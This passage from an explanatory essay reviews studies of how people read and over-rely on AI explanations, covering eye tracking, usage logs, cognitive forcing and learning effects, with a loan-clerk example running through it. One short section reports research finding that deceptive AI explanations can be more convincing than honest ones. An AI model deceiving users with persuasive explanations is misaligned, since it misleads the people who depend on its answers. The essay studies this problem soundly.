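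The wording also has to come from the model's confidence, because a language model will express doubt on request. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions. Carts that are stuck together can't do that, so a reader who took the doubt seriously would have been misled.

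Some cues don't depend on the model's confidence. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers to the same question, one drawing on relevant documents and the other on weaker sources or none. People said which they trusted more, then chose again after seeing accurate notes about each answer, such as a list of supporting passages or a statement that the answer had "no traceable origin". They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

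The study had only 21 participants, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. The notes were also close to being instructions on which answer to choose. But software can record whether it used a document, so a bank could add such notes without relying on the model's assessment of itself. The notes would show the clerk where an answer came from, although an answer with a good source can still be wrong.

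The quality of an explanation can also be a valid cue, if it is lower when the answer is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students, who examined chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Explanations helped when right diagnoses came with good explanations and wrong diagnoses came with poor ones. They did harm when the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the diagnosis. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanation misled people into agreeing.

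Making an AI's explanations more accurate can make its mistakes harder to notice, for example when it describes an X-ray better but still draws the wrong conclusion from it. Kayser and colleagues found that written explanations alone led to significant overreliance, and that adding a heat map of the image reduced it. The heat map may have helped by giving people something to compare with the X-ray.

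When fluent text carries no valid cue, people have to judge the answer by how plausible it seems. This leaves them open to persuasive mistakes and to deliberate deception. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that a deceptive explanation can be more convincing than an honest one. Adding "this may be wrong" to every answer wouldn't help people tell which answers to doubt, because the warning would always be the same. If the bank doesn't know which of the AI's answers are doubtful, it could at least tell the clerk how often the AI has been wrong about similar applications.

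## What reading times, eye tracking and usage records show

In the experiments on surface cues, researchers inferred how people read mainly from the answers they accepted. Researchers can also record what people do while an explanation is in front of them. Suppose the loan clerk's bank logs everything she does with the AI's explanation of a decision.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
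|---|---|---|
| Time on the page | The longest she can have spent reading | Whether she read at all, or was thinking, clicking or away from her desk |
| Eye tracking | Which parts she looked at, and how often | Whether she understood them |
| Scroll depth | How much of the text reached her screen | Whether she looked at it |
| Clicks | Which sources she opened | What she read once they were open |

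To learn whether her reading helped, the bank also has to know which of the AI's answers were wrong and what she decided about them.

### Slow people and slow decisions

Reading may help even when reading time is only weakly linked to accuracy, because people spend longer on hard cases, as the Bremen participants may have done. The link also depends on whether researchers compare people or decisions.

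| | Easy applications | Hard applications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick clerk | 20 s, 80% right | 40 s, 50% right | 30 s, 65% right |
| Careful clerk | 40 s, 90% right | 60 s, 60% right | 50 s, 75% right |

The careful clerk takes longer and is more accurate on both kinds of application. But if the bank pools all the decisions and groups them by time, the 20-second decisions are 80% right, the 40-second ones 70% and the 60-second ones 60%, so taking longer seems to reduce accuracy. Comparing the clerks avoids this problem, although the careful clerk may simply know more about loans.

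In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people recruited online to judge 20 claims each as true or false, such as a claim about the number of Neptune's moons. The correlation between participants' average time and average accuracy was 0.099, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

This figure combines five groups of 16 people who had very different amounts to read. Those given ten Wikipedia passages took two and a half times as long as those given a short ChatGPT explanation, but were about equally accurate (73% and 74%). Combining such groups pulls the correlation between time and accuracy towards zero, even if spending longer improves accuracy within each group.

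| Shown with the claim | Time per claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Correlation of time with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 2.5 min | 79% | 54% | 0.09 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 1.0 min | 87% | 35% | −0.54 |
| Both | 2.7 min | 87% | 43% | 0.15 |

For people who saw only the claim, the correlation was −0.18, and for people who saw ChatGPT's arguments on both sides it was −0.01.

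The correlation of −0.54 stands out because it means slower people with an explanation tended to be less accurate. With 16 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.82 to −0.06. Even if time had no effect in any of the five groups, at least one correlation this strong would turn up by chance about one time in seven.

If the relationship is real, the slow participants may have done worse because they kept second-guessing ChatGPT, not because reading did harm. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly, so people who accepted all its answers would have beaten the group's average of 74%. When people rejected a right answer, they were most often relying on their own knowledge or a guess. One person wrongly judged a claim about a music room in Alcatraz to be true because they thought they remembered it from a tour.

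Participants spent about a minute on each claim. ChatGPT's explanation of the Neptune claim is about 60 words long and takes some 15 seconds to read, so they probably had time to read the explanations in full. They still accepted 65% of the wrong answers.

The ten passages came to roughly 1,900 words, or eight minutes of reading, and people spent two and a half minutes on each claim, so they can't have read everything. The software showed only the first passage in full until they clicked on the others, and it highlighted words from the claim, which made skimming easier. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, they were right 54% of the time.

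The passages group did better at telling ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. Their judgments matched 79% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, a gap of 33 points, compared with 22 points for the explanation group. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but Irons and colleagues found the same pattern with their threatened-animal articles. Skimming independent evidence may be more useful than reading every word of an AI's argument for its own answer.

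Si and colleagues also found that people spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and took this as a sign that people weren't telling the two apart. That is probably true of most participants. But among those who rejected a wrong explanation, 40.7% said it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Two people could spend the same time reading this and only one of them notice the contradiction.

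*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, the Ms. Pacman study that reported the 0.325 correlation mentioned earlier, also compared people. Its 100 participants each answered 16 questions about AI agents that had learned to play the game. Each agent pursued one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible, and participants had to identify the goal from an explanation of the agent's behaviour.

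The correlation between each person's total time and overall accuracy has a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.49, so it is unlikely to be chance. But differences in time account for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. The researchers also compared the times for right and wrong answers to individual questions. The difference was significant for only one of the four types of explanation, a sentence describing the agent's next move, where right answers took longer. Because they ran four tests, that difference could be chance.

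The four types of explanation also differed in how much useful information they contained. People who saw a heat map of what influenced the agent's next move identified its goal 22.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Studying the heat map for longer would probably not have helped them. People who saw a description and chart of the rewards the agent expected recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life about half the time, but did little better than chance on the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it at a glance from the minus sign.

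### Doctors who looked harder at the advice than at the reasons

Eye tracking can show whether people look at the explanation at all. Researchers at Imperial College London and the University of Bayreuth used eye-tracking glasses to study physicians in a simulated intensive-care ward, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter playing the nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 physicians. The glasses recorded usable gaze data for only 19 of them, and *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses this group in more detail.

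Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They examined the patient and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI, with four explanations on the same screen:

- a text on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death
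- the five items of data that counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI

The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves and made two of the six dangerously high or low. At the end, physicians said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians would stop it | 29% | 83% |
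| Fixations on the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Fixations on the explanations | 75 | 94 |

The physicians made 37% more fixations (brief pauses of the eye on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, and nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. They were also good at telling safe advice from unsafe, letting through 71% of the safe recommendations and 17% of the unsafe ones, a difference of 54 percentage points. The study's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

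The data are too limited to establish whether physicians relied more on the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Festor and colleagues conclude that they did not, and question whether explanations protect against unsafe AI. Fixations on the explanations rose by 25%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 56%, so attention to the explanations may have risen as much as attention to the screen as a whole. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to settle this. Every physician also saw the explanations, so there was no group without them for comparison.

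The physicians didn't look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice either. They had just examined the patient and settled on their own doses, and someone who has decided on a small dose can tell that something is wrong when the AI recommends an enormous one. The researchers concede that they may have overestimated how often physicians would stop unsafe advice, because the unsafe doses were extreme. A slightly excessive dose would have been harder to spot, and the explanations might have mattered more.

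The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four types. They gave the past cases only 1.4, yet looked at them about six times as much as the panel's size would predict, a higher ratio than for any other explanation. Perhaps they were trying to work out why those patients were relevant. Readers may look at something for a long time because they find it useful or because they can't make sense of it.

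The glasses also recorded blinking, which tends to slow down when people concentrate. The physicians blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's recommendation and explanations, and 12 times a minute while looking at the chart, the monitor and the patient. Blink rate is a rough measure, but the difference fits the idea that they studied the patient more closely than the AI's screen.

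### Back to the X-ray, or away from the schedule

An explanation can also change how much people look at the evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) designed explanations to do this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Their 56 participants, who ranged from medical students to senior doctors, judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each X-ray came with an AI verdict, and six of the verdicts were wrong.

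Half the participants also had a button that opened an "evidence card", which showed a region of the X-ray to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. It gave no confidence score or further argument for the verdict. The card was closer to instructions for checking an answer than to the reasons most explanations in this field give.

| When the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
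|---|---|---|
| Eye movements between verdict and X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.3 s | 5.1 s |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The researchers had attached wrong verdicts to the same six X-rays for both groups. The differences in gaze are statistically significant, but the difference in rejected verdicts is about nine judgments out of 168, which could easily be chance. Han and colleagues do not claim that the card improved diagnosis, and they caution that looking back and forth may reflect uncertainty as well as checking.

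Many people seem to have left the card closed. The researchers logged whether participants zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card. The published figures imply that the group with the button did at least one of these things in 37.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong, so they opened the card in at most 37.5% of those cases. They rejected the wrong verdict in two-thirds of the cases where they checked and in half of the cases where they didn't. The checks may have helped, or people may have checked when they were already suspicious.

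The opposite happened in a study of hospital staffing. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had 16 nurses and ward managers use software that suggested improvements to a shift schedule, such as giving one nurse a day off. Everyone used one version with explanations and one without. Each explanation was a few words in grey under the suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

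When the advice came with explanations, the median share of participants' looking time spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, and the share spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Participants accepted about 4.5 out of six suggestions with or without explanations. Three people never noticed the explanations. Most of those who used them found them helpful.

Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people took the explanations as reassurance instead of checking the suggestions. That is plausible, since a planner can confirm that a shift has too many nurses only by looking at the schedule. But the advice area also had more text, which would attract more looks even from someone who checked everything. And a planner who knows which problem a suggestion is meant to solve has less to search for, so a shorter look at the schedule may not have led to worse decisions. The study can't rule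 this out because it did not measure whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones.

The wording of the explanations may account for much of the contrast between the two studies. "Reduction of overstaffing" is a complete reason, and a busy planner can accept it without looking further. "Check the lower corner of the lung for a blunted angle" means little to a doctor until she looks at the X-ray. The loan clerk's AI could write "poor payment record" or "compare the March and April payments with the bank statement". Both are short enough to read at a glance, but the second gives the clerk a reason to open the file.

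### What people open when nobody is testing them

People in laboratories know they are being watched, so records of ordinary use should show everyday reading better. One of the few detailed records covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Goodwin describes this study by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk in *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*. They recorded the screens and spoken comments of about 70 searchers in the United States. Each person completed eight searches, six of which produced an AI Overview.

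The median scroll depth within the AI Overviews was 30%. Only 19% of people on phones and 7.4% of those on desktops clicked on a citation. These percentages match eight of the 42 people on phones and two of the 27 on desktops. If the percentages are shares of people, about 59 of the 69 went through six AI Overviews without opening a source.

The recordings don't fully support the headline about reading a third of the text. Scroll depth shows how much of the text came onto the screen, and someone who stopped at 30% may have read that part carefully or not at all. An Overview also combines an answer with supporting material, so a person who wanted a shop's opening hours and saw them in the first line had no reason to continue.

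People who rarely clicked on citations may still have checked the information elsewhere. About a third of those who left an Overview went to Reddit, YouTube or other forums, possibly for a second opinion. Being in a study may also have made participants more careful than they are at home.

People behaved very differently in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which gave 208 participants eight claims to check. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents it had used as evidence. The documents stayed hidden until participants clicked on them, but 64% opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three people never opened any.

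The two results are further apart than the percentages suggest, because the 64% counts people who opened everything, while the 19% and 7.4% appear to count people who opened anything. The researchers note that their documents were on the page, so people could read them next to the claim and the verdict. Following a citation usually means leaving the page and finding the relevant passage on another site. In earlier experiments the researchers mention, only 10% to 28% of people clicked outside links.

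The task must have mattered too. People who search Google usually want an answer, but these participants had to judge whether the AI's answer was right. After each claim, they had to say which information they had used, and "evidence" was one of the options. Spillner and colleagues worried that people would read more carefully if they expected questions, and here everybody expected them from the second claim onwards. In early trials, some people concentrated so much on the documents that they ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then changed the main question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

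The 64% figure is probably far above what people would do in everyday chatbot use, but it shows that low click rates are not inevitable. The design made checking easier and gave people more reason to do it.

The experiment also tests the worry about the nurse schedules, because only some participants saw a written explanation with the verdict. In the table, "used" means people chose to rely on the AI's verdict instead of doing more research.

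| Shown with the verdict | Opened both documents every time | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points |

People with written explanations were much less likely to open every document, so the explanations replaced some of the checking. But they were about as good as the others at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Perhaps one document was often enough, or the explanation told them what they would have found in the other. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Each difference between gaps has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss.

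The people who skipped documents could still open them with one click when an explanation looked doubtful. People who reported more trust in the AI said they used the evidence less and the explanations more, although both relationships were weak. That could be a problem if the most trusting readers are also the ones who most need to check.

The AI Overview recordings don't allow this comparison, because they show that people skimmed but not whether the skimmers were misled. One person might get a correct answer about opening hours and another a wrong answer about a safe dose of medicine, but if both stopped a third of the way down and clicked on nothing, their records would look the same. Recording more people would not help unless somebody also checked the answers and found out what each person went on to believe or do.

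An employer could collect that kind of record more easily than a search company could. The clerk's bank could put back into her queue a few old applications that the AI had misjudged, then record whether she opened each file and whether she caught the mistake. If she caught just as many without opening the file, the bank would know that a glance is enough for mistakes of that kind. It would have good reason to make her open the file if she caught them only when she did so.

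## Experiments that make people engage more closely

The clerk may open the file mainly when she is already suspicious, so the bank's records could show her catching more mistakes when she opens it even if opening it doesn't help. To find out whether it helps, the bank would have to choose at random when she must open it. Some experiments similarly choose at random who must engage more closely with AI explanations, so they are the most direct evidence on whether close reading is necessary. If those people make better judgments than people who read as they please, the casual readers were missing useful information.

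Experimenters can get people to follow an explanation only indirectly, by delaying the AI's answer, asking people to decide first, or leaving out part of the explanation. Each of these changes the whole interaction, so people may make better judgments without having read the explanation more closely.

### Waiting, asking and deciding first

Cognitive forcing features in an interface make people think before they can accept an AI's answer, much as doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" to interrupt a snap judgment. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to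 remove 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had one of the forcing designs:

- They waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.

The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and, for each possible replacement, how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar it would taste. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. A careful reader could catch this by comparing the list with the photo.

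The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The third row is calculated from the others, using the AI's 75% accuracy.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was right | 72% | 67% | 40% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

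The forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 percentage points and raised discrimination from about 8 points to 19. But people were no more accurate overall, because they also seem to have rejected slightly more of the AI's right answers, which were three times as common as its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

The forcing designs may have led people to ignore the AI more often, which would explain part of the results, since someone who never clicks the button can't be misled by the suggestion. But people also seem to have been somewhat selective about when they ignored it. If they had ignored it at random in a little under half of the meals, they would have been correct 27% of the time when it was wrong, as they were, but only about 57% of the time when it was right, instead of the actual 67%. They could have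 been selective by sticking to the choices they felt sure of, without reading the explanations any more closely.

Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. This was reasonable, but those people were probably the least engaged, and we can't learn from the experiment what forcing would do for them.

On a five-point scale of how much people would like to use the system, the forcing designs averaged 3.62 and the immediate suggestions 3.78, which was not a significant difference. Trust didn't differ significantly either, though people found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca said that participants disliked the interventions, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, but the average ratings are less negative than that suggests. The study's evidence of a trade-off comes partly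 from a correlation. People who liked and trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong, which may only mean that trusting people accept more answers.

Forcing may also have mainly helped people who already like thinking, but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both ingredients right from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Only the first increase was statistically significant. But the two groups improved about equally (by 21 and 17 points) at finding the ingredient to remove.

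The blog post *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022) recommends some caution about the "small nudge, big effect" appeal of such designs. That seems right here, since the large change in overreliance did not make people more accurate. Forcing also isn't always needed. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, even without forcing, people caught more mistakes when the explanation made checking easy.

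### Learning as a test of engagement

People who have thought about an explanation should remember something from it. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used this idea to test whether people had engaged with explanations at all. Participants compared pictures of two meals and said which contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are high in fat.

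Participants answered three questions about each fact, each with different meals. The first question measured what they already knew. On the second they might get help from a simulated AI, and on the third they again had no help. The researchers scored improvement as a share of the maximum possible, so a score of 0.34 means people closed about a third of the gap between their first result and a perfect one.

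Each of the three experiments tested a different kind of AI help, with 251, 268 and 221 people. The last column gives the same people's learning score when they got no AI help and heard only whether their answer was right.

| AI help | Improvement with the AI | Learning | Learning without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own decision first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
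| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved the decision at hand, but people learned from the AI only when it gave an explanation and left them to work out the answer. A replication of the third experiment with at least 270 people found the same.

People who saw only the sentence "Avocados are a significant source of fat" had to find the avocado in one of the meals and draw the conclusion themselves, while people who also saw the recommendation could simply follow it. Reading time can't explain the difference between the groups, because the sentence takes about two seconds to read. Gajos and Mamykina got the idea of leaving out the recommendation from research on navigation aids. In that research, people who saw only their position on a map learned more about the area than people who also saw arrows showing where to turn, and both groups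 found their way equally well.

The second experiment is relevant to the earlier results because one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs also had people decide before seeing the AI's answer. If deciding first had reduced overreliance by making people study the explanation, they should have learned something from it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may instead have thought more about what they already knew, then accepted or rejected the AI's answer. That fits the selective pattern in the meal experiment.

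Some of the difference could have other causes. The three designs were in separate experiments, so people weren't randomly assigned between them. Green arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone but to the recommended answer in the other designs, which may have drawn attention away from the explanation. The third question came within minutes of the second, so nobody knows whether the learning lasted. As in the meal experiment, people with a high need for cognition benefited more. When shown only the explanation, they scored 0.39 for learning, compared with 0.26 for the others.

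More importantly for the loan clerk, the AI was always right, so the experiment can't show whether people who get an explanation without a recommendation are better at catching mistakes. If the clerk saw only "this applicant has missed three payments" when the file showed two, she would probably decide to decline, and she'd be just as wrong as if the AI had recommended it.

If the bank wants her to be able to judge loans when the AI is unavailable, or to notice when its standards have drifted, she needs to do some of the reasoning herself.

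### Writing before the AI will write

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doing some of the work first helps people evaluate AI text afterwards. The 398 participants each wrote an essay about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. Then, without help, they judged eight AI-generated passages about the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that it didn't support.

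One group wrote without AI, and another could have a chatbot write for them from the start. In a third group, "Engage-to-Unlock", the chatbot gave only guidance until the person's draft contained a position and an argument for it. A fourth group had the same restriction, but the software lifted it on the same schedule as for someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group. This time-matched control was meant to separate the effect of engaging from the effect of waiting.

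| | Writing | Judging passages | Flaws found and correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 min | 21.0 min | not reported separately |
| Chatbot from the start | 23.3 min | 22.2 min | 38.3% |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 28.0 min | 17.4 min | 44.2% |
| Time-matched | 27.6 min | 20.3 min | 44.7% |

The Engage-to-Unlock group spent nearly five minutes longer writing than the chatbot group, then judged the passages nearly five minutes faster. They weren't significantly more accurate, and overall accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups. The published figures imply that both groups noticed about 49% of the flaws. But when people in the Engage-to-Unlock group noticed a flaw, they identified its type correctly 90.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% in the chatbot group, so engaging first may have helped them understand the flaws they found.

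Su and colleagues suggest that people who had formed their own view of the sources needed less time to judge what the AI wrote about them. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the people who wrote without AI had done all the thinking themselves and still took 21 minutes. People may also have hurried through the second task because the first was long and they had a fixed amount of time in mind for the session. The time-matched group is evidence against this, because they spent about as long writing and were slower afterwards.

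The time-matched group was an imperfect comparison, however, because the researchers recruited it later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a timer fault kept the chatbot from unlocking when it should have for 14 of its 94 members. The group did show that people can wait without engaging closely. Of the 60 people whose chatbot unlocked on schedule, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 of those had written nothing.

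The experiment also did not test AI explanations directly, because people engaged with the sources and the passages they judged did not give reasons for an AI's answer. It supports the narrower point that someone who has already worked on a subject can read AI text about it faster without doing noticeably worse.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

A designer can withhold part of the explanation, rather than the answer, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) presents such partial explanations as a way to reduce overreliance.

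But a full explanation might work better when people can check it against something in front of them. For example, a person who sees a complete proposed route can follow it on the map and add up the distances.

Suppose a route has five stretches and the AI has made a mistake in one of them. If the explanation shows only three, the mistake has a 40% chance of being in a stretch the reader can't see. She may think harder about the missing stretches, but she has to find the right path through them herself. In terms of the earlier cost-benefit rule, she puts in more effort and has less chance of catching the error.

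Leaving out part of an explanation might work better when the full version is persuasive but impossible to check, because the reader loses little evidence and may be less inclined to accept the answer.

### Is lack of engagement really the problem?

Buçinca and colleagues, and Gajos and Mamykina, think that explanations often fail because people don't engage with them. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), Zhang, Buchner and colleagues call this an "influential perspective" but propose another reason. When people don't know the answer to a hard question, they have nothing to check the explanation against, so engaging with it more closely may not help.

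Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. It scored 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if the answers were spread evenly over all five.

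The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. On the easy ones, people who saw the highlighting accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and, according to their statistical model, ended at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of unaided people agreed on an answer. Beyond that point, highlighting may have increased overreliance.

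Zhang and colleagues distinguish this kind of difficulty from that of the mazes, where anyone could find the exit with enough effort. Suppose a biography could describe either a physician or a surgeon, and the AI has highlighted "patients" and "hospital". Those words fit both professions, so studying them for longer won't help the reader choose between the two.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers' statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not between biographies, and with only 14 biographies, one or two unusual ones could affect the results considerably. The interaction between difficulty and highlighting was only just significant for acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.039) and not significant for accuracy (p = 0.118).

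The study also barely measured engagement. In an optional survey, 91 participants rated how much they had thought about the AI's wrong predictions. Their ratings did not differ significantly between easy and hard biographies, or between people with and without highlighting. The ratings give no sign that people stopped thinking about the AI when the decision was hard, but participants may not remember how much thought they gave to each biography. The experiment didn't require anyone to engage more closely, so it can't show that closer engagement would have been useless.

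The two views can be reconciled, because people failed to benefit from explanations for different reasons in different experiments. In the nutrition experiments, the explanation contained the fact people needed, but they learned it only when they had to use it. The highlighting on the hard biographies probably didn't contain enough information to settle the question, however closely people looked at it. None of these experiments compared the two problems directly by varying both how much people had to engage and whether the explanation let them check the answer.

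### The price of making people think

Waiting 30 seconds on each of 100 loan applications would take the clerk 50 minutes, which is 25 euros of her time. If the wait changed her decisions as much as forcing changed people's choices in the meal experiment, she would accept the AI's wrong answers 16 percentage points less often, but also its right answers 5 points less often.

| Wrong AI answers (of 100) | Extra mistakes caught | Extra right answers rejected | Net change in correct decisions |
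|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.8 | 3.5 | +1.3 |
| 24 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.5 | −2.9 |

With her current AI, which is wrong 30% of the time, she would make 1.3 more correct decisions. If each correct decision is worth 10 euros to her, she would gain 13 euros, about half of what the waiting costs. If each is worth 500 euros to the bank, the bank would gain 650 euros. But if the AI were wrong only 10% of the time, the same wait would make her decisions worse on average.

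The 5-point loss comes from rounded averages, so it could be smaller or larger. The bank might also be willing to turn down some good loans if approving a bad one costs it much more.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would save time and annoy people less, but the system would need to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, and the approach would not help with mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

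Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) in which early access to a language model helped people think critically when they were short of time but could hinder them when they had enough. A clerk with a long queue may therefore do worse if she has to think through each case before seeing the AI's answer.

People may also stop using a tool that slows them down. Communications of the ACM quotes the view that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may tolerate the extra effort, but consumers usually abandon systems that require too much thought. This is a prediction about behaviour outside the laboratory, where people can switch to another chatbot.

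Friction doesn't have to be very unpleasant, though. Su and colleagues' Engage-to-Unlock group reported more effort than people who had the chatbot from the start, but not significantly more frustration or disruption, and both groups took about the same total time. The Engage-to-Unlock group could ask for guidance throughout, and sent more than twice as many messages. A bank could try something similar by letting the clerk ask the AI about the file from the start, but withholding its recommendation until she has entered her own decision and a reason for it.
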